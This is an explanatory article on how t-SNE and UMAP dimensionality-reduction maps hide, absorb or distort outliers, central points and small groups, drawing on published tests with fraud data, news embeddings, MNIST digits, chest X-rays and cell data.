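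The outlier's shares determine which cluster it joins, and they go mostly to its nearest neighbours in the original space. *A more globally accurate dimensionality reduction method using triplets* (2018) describes a test in which one point from the cluster for the digit 8 was moved far away in a random direction. t-SNE drew the point inside the cluster for 0, which had become the nearest one. The map therefore showed which cluster was nearest to the point, but not that this cluster was far away.

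The theorem also assumes that the forces balance exactly, whereas real programs stop after a set number of steps. This probably matters little when the points start in a tiny clump, as they did for van der Maaten and Hinton, because the outlier starts close to the others. An outlier that started very far away might stay there, because the pull weakens with distance and the program could stop before the outlier had moved far.

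### UMAP's guaranteed link

UMAP removes the distance to an outlier more directly, by subtracting the distance to its nearest neighbour from the distance to each of its neighbours. If *k* is 3 and the outlier's neighbours are at distances 100, 101 and 102, their weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17, the same as for neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3.

A link's weight therefore depends more on whether a point has closer neighbours than on the distance itself. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with six objects and *k* = 3. One object has no neighbour closer than 0.75, and its links at that distance have a weight of 1. Two other objects are also 0.75 apart, but each has closer neighbours, and their link has a weight of only 0.58. The closest pair, 0.5 apart, also has a weight of 1, so an isolated object can have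 as strong a link as the most similar pair.

The outlier's nearest neighbour usually has many closer points, so it gives the outlier a weight of zero in return. The fuzzy union still keeps the link at full strength:

$$1 + 0 - 1 \times 0 = 1$$

*The Theory behind UMAP?* (2026) points out that a fuzzy union can use other formulas to combine the two weights. Taking the larger weight, for example, would also give 1. If UMAP instead multiplied the weights, two points would be linked only if each was among the other's nearest neighbours. This link would then have a weight of zero, and an outlier that was not among any other point's neighbours would have no links.

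The outlier's weaker links also survive the union. UMAP makes the weights from each point to its neighbours add up to $\log_2 k$, which is about 3.9 for the default of 15 neighbours. An outlier that is on no other point's neighbour list keeps this total after the union. The union at most doubles the average total, because it adds no more to each point's total than the weights from other points to it, which also average $\log_2 k$. The outlier therefore has at least half the average total, as in t-SNE.

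In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville treat the data as a sample from a curved surface and assume that no point on it is isolated from the rest. They consider this safe for real data. The assumption may be reasonable for most points, but it fails for an isolated outlier, such as a corrupted input. UMAP still gives such a point a full-strength link to its nearest neighbor, which draws it close to the rest on the map.

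During layout, this link pulls the two points together, and the published loss includes no repulsion between them. The loss multiplies the repulsion between two points by one minus the weight of their link, and this link has a weight of one. For the pair alone, the loss would be lowest with the outlier directly on top of its neighbour. On each pass, the published algorithm applies a link's pull with a probability equal to its weight, so this link pulls on every pass. The neighbour also has links to its own cluster, which help hold it in place while the outlier moves towards it.

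Random pushes and the outlier's other links can still keep the two points apart. Theorem 9 doesn't limit the outlier number of a UMAP map, because UMAP's forces follow different formulas. In experiments, Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP tended to place outliers deeper inside clusters than t-SNE did.

Before the union, the weights still contain evidence that the outlier is isolated, because it gives weight to other points but receives little or none back. *An Entropy Based Outlier Score and its Application to Novelty Detection* (2020) uses this to score each point. The score is found by subtracting each weight the point receives from 1 and multiplying the results. A point that receives no weight scores 1, the highest possible.

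UMAP's guaranteed link also distorts this score. Any point that is another point's nearest neighbour receives a weight of 1, which puts a zero into the product and makes the point's score zero. Two outliers that were each other's nearest neighbour would both score zero, however far they were from everything else. The paper therefore adjusts the weights before computing the score.

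## Do outliers disappear from maps in practice?

In most published tests, t-SNE and UMAP place isolated outliers inside or at the edge of a cluster of ordinary points, even when the outliers are very far from the rest of the data. There is also good evidence that maps can reveal anomalies, but most of it concerns either groups of similar anomalies or points on the border between two classes.

### Frauds and news articles

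Bergam and colleagues compared t-SNE with PCA on a dataset of 284,807 financial transactions, of which 492 (0.17%) are fraudulent. They sampled 5,050 transactions, including 50 frauds, each described by 30 numbers. The t-SNE map mixed the frauds in with the ordinary transactions, while the PCA map kept most of them apart.

These frauds may have been fairly mild outliers. Each had an outlier number above zero, which only means that some flat boundary separates it from all the ordinary transactions. In 30 dimensions, even an ordinary point can meet this condition. Suppose the 30 numbers followed independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A typical transaction would be about 5.5 from the centre (the square root of 30), but the most extreme of 5,000 others would reach only about 3.7 in the same direction. A boundary between 3.7 and 5.5 would therefore separate the typical transaction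 from the rest. Real transactions are less regular, but an outlier number above zero is still not enough to make a point extreme.

The sample also helped PCA, because frauds made up 1% of it, nearly six times their share of the full dataset. A small group adds variance roughly in proportion to its size, so including more frauds shifted PCA's axes further towards them than the full dataset would have.

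Bergam and colleagues don't say whether the 30 numbers were already principal components, meaning coordinates along the axes of an earlier PCA. An earlier PCA would probably have little effect on the comparison between PCA and t-SNE. If it kept all its axes, it only rotated the data, which changes no distances, so both methods would draw the same maps as they would without it. If it dropped the axes with the least variance, t-SNE would lose some information while the two axes on a PCA map would stay nearly the same, which could favour PCA slightly.

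A second test used more extreme outliers. RoBERTa, a language model, turned 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Bergam and colleagues then added 1,100 artificial outliers, a third of all the points. On the t-SNE map, the outliers disappeared into the clusters, and the five topics remained about as clear as before.

They measured clarity with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It runs from -1 to 1, and high values indicate well-separated groups. They computed it only for the original articles, so it shows that the outliers left the topics intact, but where the outliers went has to be judged from the picture.

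Much of this result comes from how they made the outliers. They drew them at random around the average article, with a variance of 32, although the articles were at most about 1.5 apart. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so an outlier at distance *R* from the average is about *R* from every article but about 1.4*R* from every other outlier. All 1,100 outliers were therefore isolated from each other, and their nearest neighbours were articles, so t-SNE pulled them towards the articles.

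UMAP also absorbed distant outliers. It placed them deeper inside clusters than t-SNE did, which could make the BBC topics less distinct.

In tests with synthetic data, PCA roughly preserved the outlier number, while t-SNE seldom showed one above 0.2. If the rest of the map is 5 cm wide, 0.2 corresponds to a gap of 1 cm, which a careful reader would notice. Sometimes t-SNE's number was zero, which means there was no gap. But when Bergam and colleagues added 100 outliers to two clusters, the outliers dominated the PCA map and made the clusters hard to see.

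### Earlier tests

*A more globally accurate dimensionality reduction method using triplets* reported a similar result in 2018, from a test that added a shifted 8 to MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. t-SNE and the related method LargeVis both drew the shifted 8 inside the cluster of zeros. Adding this one outlier also rearranged whole clusters relative to each other with both methods.

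The paper's own method, TriMap, drew the digit far from everything else. TriMap fits the map to triplets of points, each a statement of the form "*i* is closer to *j* than to *k*". Some triplets are random, so they include comparisons between distant points that a list of nearest neighbours leaves out. The same researchers developed TriMap and designed the test, which involved only one outlier, but they report consistent results over many runs. They also found that t-SNE scored best on a standard measure of how well a map preserves neighbours. That measure is an average, so one misplaced digit barely affects it.

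In 2022, Herrmann and colleagues tested UMAP on two clusters and two outliers that already lay on a plane. UMAP could have produced a perfect map by leaving every point where it was, so a lack of room can't explain any distortion. But with 15 neighbours per point, it moved both outliers into the clusters. When they scattered noise points evenly around the clusters, UMAP drew those into the nearest cluster too. The likely cause is UMAP's guaranteed link from every point to its nearest neighbour, which Herrmann and colleagues suspect makes it generally impossible for UMAP to preserve outliers.

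They also measured the effect on Target, a two-dimensional dataset of 770 points in six groups, four of which consist of a few outliers. They clustered the points with DBSCAN and compared the result with the true groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. The best score was 1 on the original data and 0.97 on the UMAP map. The loss looks small mainly because nearly all the points belong to the two large groups.

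### The case for t-SNE and UMAP

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) strongly criticise how people use these methods, but they consider both suitable for finding outliers. They reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics and sorted the uses of maps into seven tasks. They also consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours and clusters, but think PCA and MDS are better for judging distances between points, distances between clusters, the density of clusters and the separation of labelled classes.

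t-SNE and UMAP link even an isolated outlier to ordinary points, so the outlier still has neighbours. This weakens the argument that these methods should separate outliers from clusters because they clearly distinguish neighbours from non-neighbours. The argument would hold if an outlier had no neighbours.

The review found t-SNE in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31, often for tasks that Jeon and colleagues consider unsuitable. About 44% of the papers include no reason for the choice of method. Of 12 practitioners interviewed, three said they used UMAP because they feared reviewers would criticise an alternative, and four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA.

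These counts of misuse depend on how Jeon and colleagues classified the tasks. They counted looking for outliers with t-SNE as correct use and looking for them with PCA as misuse, although PCA did better on the frauds.

Jeon and colleagues cite a user study by Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, as experimental evidence on outliers, but none of the study's four tasks involved finding an outlier. The 60 participants looked at maps that 12 methods had made of eight datasets. They were asked to select the clusters, select the cluster containing a highlighted point, find the cluster nearest to a given one, and find the densest cluster.

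The task with the highlighted point comes closest to testing whether outliers disappear. For each dataset, Xia and colleagues chose the point with the lowest silhouette score in the original space, usually one near the border of its class. Participants saw it in red among grey points and drew a line around the cluster they thought contained it. With UMAP, 85.8% of the points they selected belonged to the highlighted point's class, and with t-SNE 85.1%, the two highest figures among the 12 methods.

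Every highlighted point had a correct class, so the experiment didn't test whether people could recognise that a point belonged to no cluster. A method did well if it placed a borderline point clearly inside its own class. Placing a true outlier inside a cluster in the same way would make it look like an ordinary member.

The test conditions also favoured t-SNE and UMAP. Xia and colleagues chose datasets whose classes were visibly separate on at least one method's map. Twenty graduate students then picked the best of five settings for each method that needed tuning. The students knew the number and size of the classes, which someone searching for unknown anomalies does not.

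The study fits better with a narrower meaning of "outlier". Jeon and colleagues describe the task as deciding whether a point is a cluster member or an outlier, and say that analysts typically use it to check class labels. A map can be very useful for this because it places a mislabelled point among its neighbours, where its wrong colour stands out.

### Searching for strange digits on a map

The UMAP documentation's *Outlier detection using UMAP* searches more directly for anomalies, again in the 70,000 MNIST digits. It uses the local outlier factor, an algorithm that gives a point a high outlier score when the density around it is much lower than the density around its neighbours.

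UMAP's developers first ran this algorithm on the 784 pixel values of each image and selected the 100 most outlying digits. This took about an hour and a half, and the selected digits looked somewhat odd. They then ran it on the coordinates of a UMAP map, which was much faster. Many of the digits it selected were considerably stranger, with warped shapes or very unusual line thickness, and some were hard to recognise as digits.

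So a UMAP map keeps some traces of unusual inputs. An algorithm can flag a point because of a small gap between it and a tight cluster, even if nobody would spot it among 70,000 others. Some of the strange digits may also have had neighbours in several clusters, which would leave them between clusters instead of inside one.

The test doesn't show that the map preserved the outliers of the original space. UMAP's developers judged the results by eye and had no list of digits that the search should have found. They warn that people who expect a digit to be strange tend to find something strange about it. They don't report how many of the first 100 digits were also among the second 100, which would have measured how many outliers the map preserved. Their published code displays only 70 of the 100 digits for each of these two searches.

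They then changed a setting called `set_op_mix_ratio`, which controls how UMAP combines the two weights of a link. The default is 1, which gives the fuzzy union. At 0, UMAP uses the intersection, which multiplies the two weights. A value *r* in between gives a mixture:

$$v_{ij} = r\,(v_{j|i} + v_{i|j} - v_{j|i}v_{i|j}) + (1-r)\,v_{j|i}v_{i|j}$$

For an isolated outlier's link to its nearest neighbour, the union is typically 1 and the product 0. At *r* = 0.25, the link therefore has a weight of

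$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.25$$

If the link between two points has a weight of 1 in both directions, the union and the product are both 1, so the link keeps its full strength at any setting. The table shows how other links change.

| Weights in the two directions | Union (*r* = 1) | Mixture (*r* = 0.25) | Intersection (*r* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
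| 0.41 and 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.41 and 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0 |

If an outlier is on no other point's neighbour list, the lower setting reduces each of its links to a quarter of its former weight. With 15 neighbours, the total weight of its links falls from about 3.9 to about 1. UMAP then pulls the outlier towards the clusters less often. But each pull comes with a few random pushes, which also become less frequent, so the lower setting doesn't guarantee a visible gap.

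UMAP's developers tried *r* = 0.25 and ran the local outlier factor again. The selection included more digits with extremely thick or thin lines, as well as corrupted images with extra lines, dots or blurring, but the overall map was less well structured. They recommend an intermediate value because a full intersection would tend to break the rest of the data into many unconnected pieces.

### Unexpected X-rays

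In *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets Using UMAP*, Islam and Fleischer (2024) ran X-rays through DenseNet-121, an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs, and made UMAP maps of the activation vectors from its final layer. One of the datasets, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 images and should contain only frontal views of the chest, but a small separate cluster on the map contained 92 side views.

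A map of 223,414 images from another dataset, CheXpert, also had small clusters away from the main ones. One contained 107 images with block-shaped artefacts, another had 88 with vertical artefacts, and a third had 19 of pure noise. The errors in both datasets had passed the checks made before publication. Islam and Fleischer found them without error labels by opening the images in unusual clusters, which is how people hope to use such maps.

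A separate cluster doesn't always indicate an error. Most of the small clusters in ChestX-ray14 consisted of images from a single patient. One cluster contained 46 X-rays of one patient and a single X-ray of another.

Islam and Fleischer also compared UMAP with PCA, t-SNE, TriMap and a related method called PaCMAP, using the 88 CheXpert images with vertical artefacts rather than the 92 side views. UMAP kept the images with artefacts together and apart from the rest, while the other methods scattered them among ordinary X-rays.

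This comparison is biased towards UMAP, because Islam and Fleischer took the 88 images from a cluster on a UMAP map. The test omits any image with the same artefact that UMAP placed elsewhere, and any group that only t-SNE separated. A fair comparison would select the images without using any map.

Islam and Fleischer repeated the UMAP map with a second network, ResNet-50, also trained on ordinary photographs. Most of the 88 images again stood apart, which is somewhat more independent support. With networks trained on chest X-rays, UMAP scattered the images inside the large cluster. Islam and Fleischer suggest that these networks ignore the artefacts. If so, the activation vectors would contain little information about the artefacts for a map to show.

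### Why the results differ

The biggest difference between these tests is whether the anomalies had other anomalies near them. There are 92 side views, so the 15 nearest neighbours of each one can all be side views. If they are, and no frontal X-ray has a side view among its own 15, there are no links between the two groups and UMAP only pushes them apart. By contrast, the nearest neighbours of the artificial outliers among the BBC articles were all ordinary articles.

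In another test, Islam and Fleischer suspected that a dataset of 5,106 finger X-rays contained some mislabelled chest X-rays, so they added 100 known chest X-rays as companions and made a UMAP map of the whole set. The added images formed a cluster that also contained two X-rays labelled "finger", both of which showed a chest. Without the added images, these two could not have filled each other's neighbour lists, so UMAP would have linked them to finger X-rays.

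This may also explain the result of the fraud test. Fifty frauds could form a separate cluster if they resembled each other, but fraud can take many forms. Bergam and colleagues don't report how many of each fraud's nearest neighbours were also frauds. If most of those neighbours were ordinary transactions, the t-SNE map showed the correct neighbours and distorted only their distances from the frauds.

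Labels also affect whether readers notice outliers on a map. Bergam and colleagues coloured the frauds, so readers can see that t-SNE mixed them in with ordinary transactions. Without the colours, they would look like ordinary transactions. Xia and colleagues likewise highlighted the point that participants had to judge, so nobody had to find it. The X-ray clusters are stronger evidence that maps can help with screening because they were visible without colouring or highlighting.

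A t-SNE map may leave an outlier just beyond the edge of a cluster, where an attentive reader or an algorithm can find it. But because of the limit in Theorem 9, its position can't show how extreme it is.

Finally, the settings can change the result, especially for small groups. With 15 neighbours per point, all 15 neighbours of a noise image can be other noise images, since there are 19 in the group. With 50, at least 32 would have to come from outside the group, and UMAP would link the group to ordinary X-rays. Readers often can't check for this, because almost none of the studies that Jeon and colleagues examined reported their settings.

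## What happens to anomalies between clusters or near the centre?

An anomaly between two clusters in the original space often ends up inside one of them on a t-SNE or UMAP map, where it looks like an ordinary member. An anomaly near the average of all the data may become a neighbour of most other points and so disrupt the whole map.

### Textures in the deer cluster

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test on activations. They took 2,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as deer and trucks, and added 1,000 photographs of textures. ResNet-18 turned each image into an activation vector. The texture photographs were out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they came from a different source than the network's training data.

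On a t-SNE map with a perplexity of 100, some of the textures landed inside the clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. In the original space, these textures resembled several classes without clearly belonging to any. Without colours to mark the textures, a reader would take them for typical deer or trucks.

When t-SNE draws a distant outlier next to its nearest cluster, the map hides how unusual the outlier is but still shows correctly which cluster is nearest. A texture between the deer and truck clusters has no single correct cluster, so drawing it among the deer hides both its strangeness and its resemblance to trucks.

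### Placing one new point

t-SNE has no formula for placing a new input, so Liu and colleagues use what they call a leave-one-out map. They freeze every point on a finished map, add one new input, and find the position that minimises the new point's loss. Repeating this for different inputs shows how position on the map depends on the input.

For t-SNE, the part of the loss that depends on the new point's position is

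$$L = 2\sum_i p_i \log(1 + d_i^2) + \log\left(Z_0 + 2\sum_i \frac{1}{1+d_i^2}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the new point's affinity to frozen point *i*, $d_i$ is the distance between them on the map, and $Z_0$ is the total *Z* for the frozen points alone. The first term attracts the new point to its neighbours, and the second repels it from all the points.

Liu and colleagues then moved the new input in a straight line from the centre of one cluster to the centre of another in the original space. The position with the lowest loss was still on the first cluster's side of the map at 47% of the way, but on the second cluster's side at 48%. Moving the input by 1% of the distance between the centres therefore moved its point across the gap. They found the same pattern with UMAP.

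An input halfway between two clusters is about as ambiguous as it can be, but the map shows it as clearly belonging to one of them. A tiny difference that may be only noise determines which one.

### Why the position jumps

A simplified example shows why the jump happens. Suppose each cluster has shrunk to a single spot on the map and the two spots are 20 units apart. The table gives the attraction part of the loss, which is $\log(1+d^2)$ averaged over the new point's neighbours, for three possible positions of the new point.

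| Share of affinity to the first and second clusters | At the first cluster | Halfway | At the second cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 1.8 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 55% and 45% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 50% and 50% | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 45% and 55% | 3.3 | 4.6 | 2.7 |

The halfway position is the worst of the three in every row, even when the affinities are evenly split. The logarithm grows more slowly as distance increases, so the loss is lower with half the neighbours at distance 0 and half at 20 than with all of them at 10. As the affinities shift gradually from one cluster to the other, the best position stays near the first cluster and then switches to the second.

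The halfway point is a saddle point of this loss. Moving towards either cluster lowers the loss, while moving sideways, away from both, raises it. Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about such saddle points. The table leaves out repulsion, which tends to push points into the gap because few points are there. However, their experiment used the full loss, and the position still jumped.

In SNE, the attraction part of the loss grows with the squared distance instead of its logarithm. If a point's affinities were split 55% to 45% between two clusters 20 units apart, attraction alone would place it 9 units from the first and 11 from the second. The point would move smoothly across the gap as its affinities changed. The Student-t curve that opens gaps between clusters therefore also makes it hard for a point to stay in a gap. UMAP's attraction is also logarithmic at long range, which is consistent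 with it showing the same jump.

### Is it fair to freeze the other points?

In a real run of t-SNE, a new point can also move the others. Liu and colleagues checked this by running t-SNE with and without one point and comparing the positions of the rest. The errors were about 0.03 to 0.07, where zero means no other point moved, so the frozen map is a fair approximation in the cases they tested.

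They started the second run from the finished map of the first. This is reasonable because two runs from different starting positions can differ for reasons unrelated to the new point. But it also makes a small error more likely, since the points begin in a layout that already suits them. The check shows that adding or removing one point barely changes an existing layout, but a fresh run could still settle into a different one.

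The leave-one-out map also describes only one new input at a time, whereas the texture test had 1,000. If most of a texture's neighbours are other textures, they can keep each other outside the ordinary clusters, as the side-view X-rays did on Islam and Fleischer's map. This may be why t-SNE placed only some of the textures in those clusters. A single ambiguous input has no similar neighbours to keep it in place, so the jump is more likely to affect it.

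### Gaps that the data may not contain

If a mapping method pushes points that lie between clusters to one side or the other, it can create a gap where the data has none, or widen a small one. The map then makes ambiguous inputs look rarer than they are.

*EmbedOR* (2025), which introduces a rival to UMAP and t-SNE, reports that UMAP placed the 1s in the MNIST digits far from both the 4s and the 7s, although some of these digits are easily confused. UMAP and t-SNE also stretched the distances between points that were close in the original data more than the new method did. This distance comparison favours *EmbedOR* because it used that method's own measure to decide which pairs were close. The confusion between 1s and 7s is plausible without that measure, since many people write them almost identically.

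Weaker evidence comes from a neural network that decodes radio signals. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) compares clusters found in one layer's activations with and without UMAP. UMAP made the clusters more compact, but they corresponded less well to the physical conditions of the radio channel. The paper suggests that UMAP may have torn a continuous region into pieces. Other settings might have given a different result.

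Tearing also separates ordinary neighbours. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes maps that split a neighbourhood into fragments, placing points that are close together in the original space as far apart as points that are very different. A reader who sees two clusters may then mistake an input between them for a rare hybrid when it belongs to a continuous range of ordinary inputs.

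Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE map can't show how strongly the data is clustered. t-SNE's shares depend only on the differences between squared distances, so adding the same number to every squared distance doesn't change the possible maps. But adding a large number makes all the distances nearly equal in proportion, so the clusters in the original space almost vanish.

Bergam and colleagues used this to build an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The impostor's clusters were far weaker than the real ones, but its t-SNE map looked essentially the same. Reducing the data with PCA first, as many researchers do, breaks the exact equality, but they still found datasets with similar maps and very different cluster strengths.

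The impostor keeps the order of each point's neighbours, so its map is accurate in that sense. The map misleads only readers who interpret the width of the gap. In anomaly screening, an empty gap is therefore not evidence that an input falling within it would be unusual.

Small differences in distance can also change a map greatly when all the distances are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Carefully chosen changes produced very different t-SNE maps, and UMAP was similarly unstable. Random noise would rarely produce such neat patterns, but many high-dimensional datasets have fairly similar distances between points.

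### A single point at the centre

Similar distances between points also give a central point its influence, because it can then be the nearest neighbour of most other points. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters (round clouds that thin out from the centre) in 2,000 dimensions. The t-SNE map showed both clusters clearly, but the clusters disappeared when the researchers added a central point.

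The same happened in datasets of 1,000 and 5,000 points. A single point changed the positions of nearly all the others, which is a serious exception to the assumption behind the leave-one-out map.

A large part of most points' total affinity goes to the central point, so less remains for the other members of their own cluster. t-SNE then places these points near the central one instead of near their own cluster.

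The size of its share depends on the perplexity. For a rough estimate, suppose that all 400 points are equally far from each other and that the central point is nearer to each of them. If an ordinary point gives a share *m* to the central point and divides the rest equally among the other 399, the perplexity requires that

$$-m\log_2 m - (1-m)\log_2(1-m) + (1-m)\log_2 399 = \log_2(\text{perplexity})$$

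The left side is the entropy of the shares. Solving for *m* gives the following values.

| Perplexity | Share that each point gives to the central point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 30 | 55% |
| 50 | 46% |
| 100 | 34% |

At a perplexity of 30, pairs that include this one point would account for more than half of all the affinity in the dataset. A higher perplexity weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. A larger dataset strengthens it, and with 5,000 points the share at a perplexity of 30 rises to about 67%. This is consistent with the larger tests, where the clusters still disappeared.

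The equation doesn't include how much nearer the central point is, because t-SNE chooses each width to match the perplexity. If the other distances were exactly equal, a slightly nearer point would receive the same share as a much nearer one. In real data the distances vary, so the central point must be nearer by more than that variation to receive this share. This condition is easily met in a round Gaussian cluster in 2,000 dimensions, where squared distances between points typically vary by only about 3%, while squared distances to the centre are about half as large.

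The wider bell curves cause a second problem. When one point receives more than half of the affinity, t-SNE has to spread the rest over hundreds of other points to keep the perplexity at 30. Points in the wrong cluster then receive nearly as much affinity as points in the right one, unless the clusters are very far apart.

### Two datasets with the same maps

Bergam and colleagues prove how much information can be lost at a perplexity of 1, where each point gives all its affinity to its nearest neighbour. They compare two datasets of the same size. In the first, all squared distances are 1, so there are no clusters and the silhouette score is zero. The second has two equal clusters, with squared distances of 1 within a cluster and 3 between clusters, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.42.

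They then add a point at the average of each dataset. Its squared distance to every other point is just under 1/2 in the first dataset and just under 1 in the second. This makes it the nearest neighbour of every other point in both datasets, so all their affinity goes to it and none to each other. The affinities in the two datasets are now identical, so t-SNE has the same set of possible maps for both.

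The theorem describes an extreme case, because nobody would normally choose a perplexity of 1. The experiments matter more in practice because they show similar damage at ordinary settings.

### Central points in real data

In a test on real data, Bergam and colleagues added 220 artificial points to the 2,225 BBC articles, an increase of about 10%. The silhouette score of the five topics on the t-SNE map fell by half.

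Bergam and colleagues placed their artificial points between topics, rather than at the overall average, to connect articles that belong apart. They first ran k-means, an algorithm that divides data into a chosen number of groups and finds the centre of each. For each artificial point, they picked one of these centres and averaged it with the mean of ten random articles. They report that using two centres worked well.

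Averaging removes most of what makes each article distinctive. If the articles' differences from their average were unrelated, a typical difference of 10 units would shrink to about 3.2 in an average of ten articles. Averaging that result with a centre would halve the difference to 1.6. An artificial point would then be much closer to a typical article than two typical articles are to each other.

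The BBC result shows that points like these can damage a map of real language-model vectors. Bergam and colleagues designed the points to cause this damage, so the result doesn't show that real inputs cause it by accident. Such points would also be hard to notice on the map, since ordinary points tend to surround them. A reader might see only that the topics overlap and attribute the overlap to the language model.

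### Why UMAP and PCA react differently

In a test with 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters, adding one central point disrupted the UMAP map less than the t-SNE map, although several such points could change the shapes of the clusters considerably. Bergam and colleagues describe UMAP's responses as quite diverse.

UMAP's fixed weights probably explain part of the difference. With 15 neighbours, the central point's weight of 1 is only about 26% of an ordinary point's total, compared with 55% in the t-SNE estimate. The other 14 neighbours are the next-nearest points, which mostly belong to that point's own cluster if the clusters are well separated. More central points would fill more of the 15 neighbour places, so UMAP's advantage should shrink.

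A point exactly at the average barely distorts a PCA map, because it adds no variance. The two axes stay the same, and the point appears in the middle of the map. In the test with 400 points, the PCA map showed both clusters with the central point between them.

PCA and t-SNE therefore fail on opposite kinds of anomaly. Distant outliers can dominate a PCA map but have little effect on the clusters of a t-SNE map. On the BBC articles, 220 central points did more harm to the t-SNE map than five times as many distant ones. An anomaly's effect on t-SNE depends on how many other points have it as a near neighbour, which may be all of them for a central point but is almost none for a distant outlier.

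A stable result under one kind of change is thus weak evidence of stability under another. Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, make this point about resampling a dataset, adding noise to it and adding outliers. They found that t-SNE can do well on standard quality measures and still produce unstable clusters when the data changes slightly.

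### When distant points do take over a UMAP map

Distant points can noticeably affect a UMAP map. On one of Ning and colleagues' maps of language-model activations, extreme outliers were so far away that the main cluster took up only a small area. The cluster still showed the main pattern of interest, a difference between vectors from two kinds of model component.

Ning and colleagues examined the first 15 of their 64 passages and found outliers in two. One passage contained a single outlier, and the other contained several from a repeated token with a vertical bar. The repeated tokens had similar vectors, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. One of these tokens had a low similarity to the other passage's single outlier, but UMAP drew the two almost on top of each other. So the map correctly showed these points as unusual but wrongly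 made them look alike.

The outliers appeared on nearly every map that Ning and colleagues made from 500,000 vectors, but were absent from many maps made from 100,000. The full collection had 5.8 million vectors, so the smaller samples may have missed the unusual ones. Ning and colleagues note that such a miss is very unlikely if the collection contains hundreds of them.

Neighbour lists are another possible explanation. Suppose 200 vectors in the collection resemble each other and differ from the rest. A sample of 100,000 would contain about three of them on average, too few to fill a list of 15 neighbours, so UMAP would link them to ordinary points and pull them towards those points. A sample of 500,000 would contain about 17, enough to fill each other's lists, so they could appear separately, as the side-view X-rays did. Ning and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it would account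 for the single outlier only if similar vectors occurred elsewhere in the collection.

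## Do small groups and sparse regions survive?

A rare group usually stays visible on a t-SNE or UMAP map if it has enough members to fill each other's neighbour lists, and smaller groups sometimes do too. However, the map doesn't show how varied the group is, and it can split ordinary data into small clusters that look like rare groups. The settings that keep small groups visible also make these false clusters more common.

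### Ten similar inputs at a perplexity of 30

Suppose ten inputs resemble each other and differ from everything else in the dataset, so each has only nine close neighbours. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE must spread each point's affinity as widely as if it had 30 equal neighbours. It therefore gives each of the ten the equivalent of about 21 neighbours from outside the group, however far away they are.

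The cost to the group depends on how many outsiders share this affinity. If *g* is the size of the group, *M* the number of outsiders and *q* the total share that goes to them, and if all companions are equally close and all outsiders equally far, the perplexity requires that

$$-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q) + (1-q)\log_2(g-1) + q\log_2 M = \log_2 30$$

The table gives the solutions for *q*. The second column has just enough outsiders to bring the number of neighbours to 30, which is possible only if the outsiders are as close as the companions.

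| Group size | Share to outsiders, fewest possible | Share to outsiders, 100 of them | Share to outsiders, 10,000 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 59% | 30% |
| 5 | 87% | 42% | 19% |
| 10 | 70% | 26% | 12% |
| 20 | 37% | 9% | 4% |
| 31 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fast versions of t-SNE usually assign affinity only to a point's nearest neighbours, about three times as many as the perplexity, so the column for 100 outsiders is the most realistic for a distinct group. t-SNE then averages the affinities in both directions between each pair of points. This roughly halves the group's affinities to outsiders, because ordinary points assign almost no affinity to the group. A group of ten would end up with about 15% of its affinity on outsiders.

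A group smaller than the perplexity can therefore stay together. Its members still attract each other strongly, but their links to outside points pull the group towards the bulk of the data. It may end up as a small clump at the edge of a large cluster, where it is easy to miss unless its points are coloured differently.

### UMAP needs fewer companions

With 15 neighbours, a point's UMAP weights add up to about 3.9, and none can exceed 1. So four neighbours at about the same distance from the point can account for the whole total.

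Suppose one of the ten inputs has the other nine at distances 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.8, and six inputs from outside the group, all at distance 3, fill the rest of its neighbor list. Each of those six then gets a weight of only about 0.005, so its link pulls about once in 200 passes.

A group of three lacks this protection, because the other two members can supply at most 2 of each point's total weight of 3.9, and about half must go to points outside the group. The minimum group size at the default setting is therefore closer to five similar inputs than to 15, though a group whose internal distances vary a lot needs more. Islam and Fleischer's 19 X-rays of pure noise might stay apart even with 50 neighbours per point, if their links to ordinary X-rays were very weak.

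These calculations cover only the affinities. UMAP also has stronger attraction relative to repulsion than t-SNE does, and this can merge small groups that t-SNE keeps apart.

### Evidence from rare cell types

Most of the evidence on small groups comes from single-cell biology. Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, which gives a long list of numbers much like an activation vector. They then use a two-dimensional map of the cells to look for cell types, some of them very rare.

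Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, tested t-SNE on 15,500 artificial data points drawn from 15 round clusters in 50 dimensions. Five clusters had 100 points each, five had 1,000 and five had 2,000. At a perplexity of 30, all 15 clusters were visible. At a perplexity of 155, the five smallest clusters moved together.

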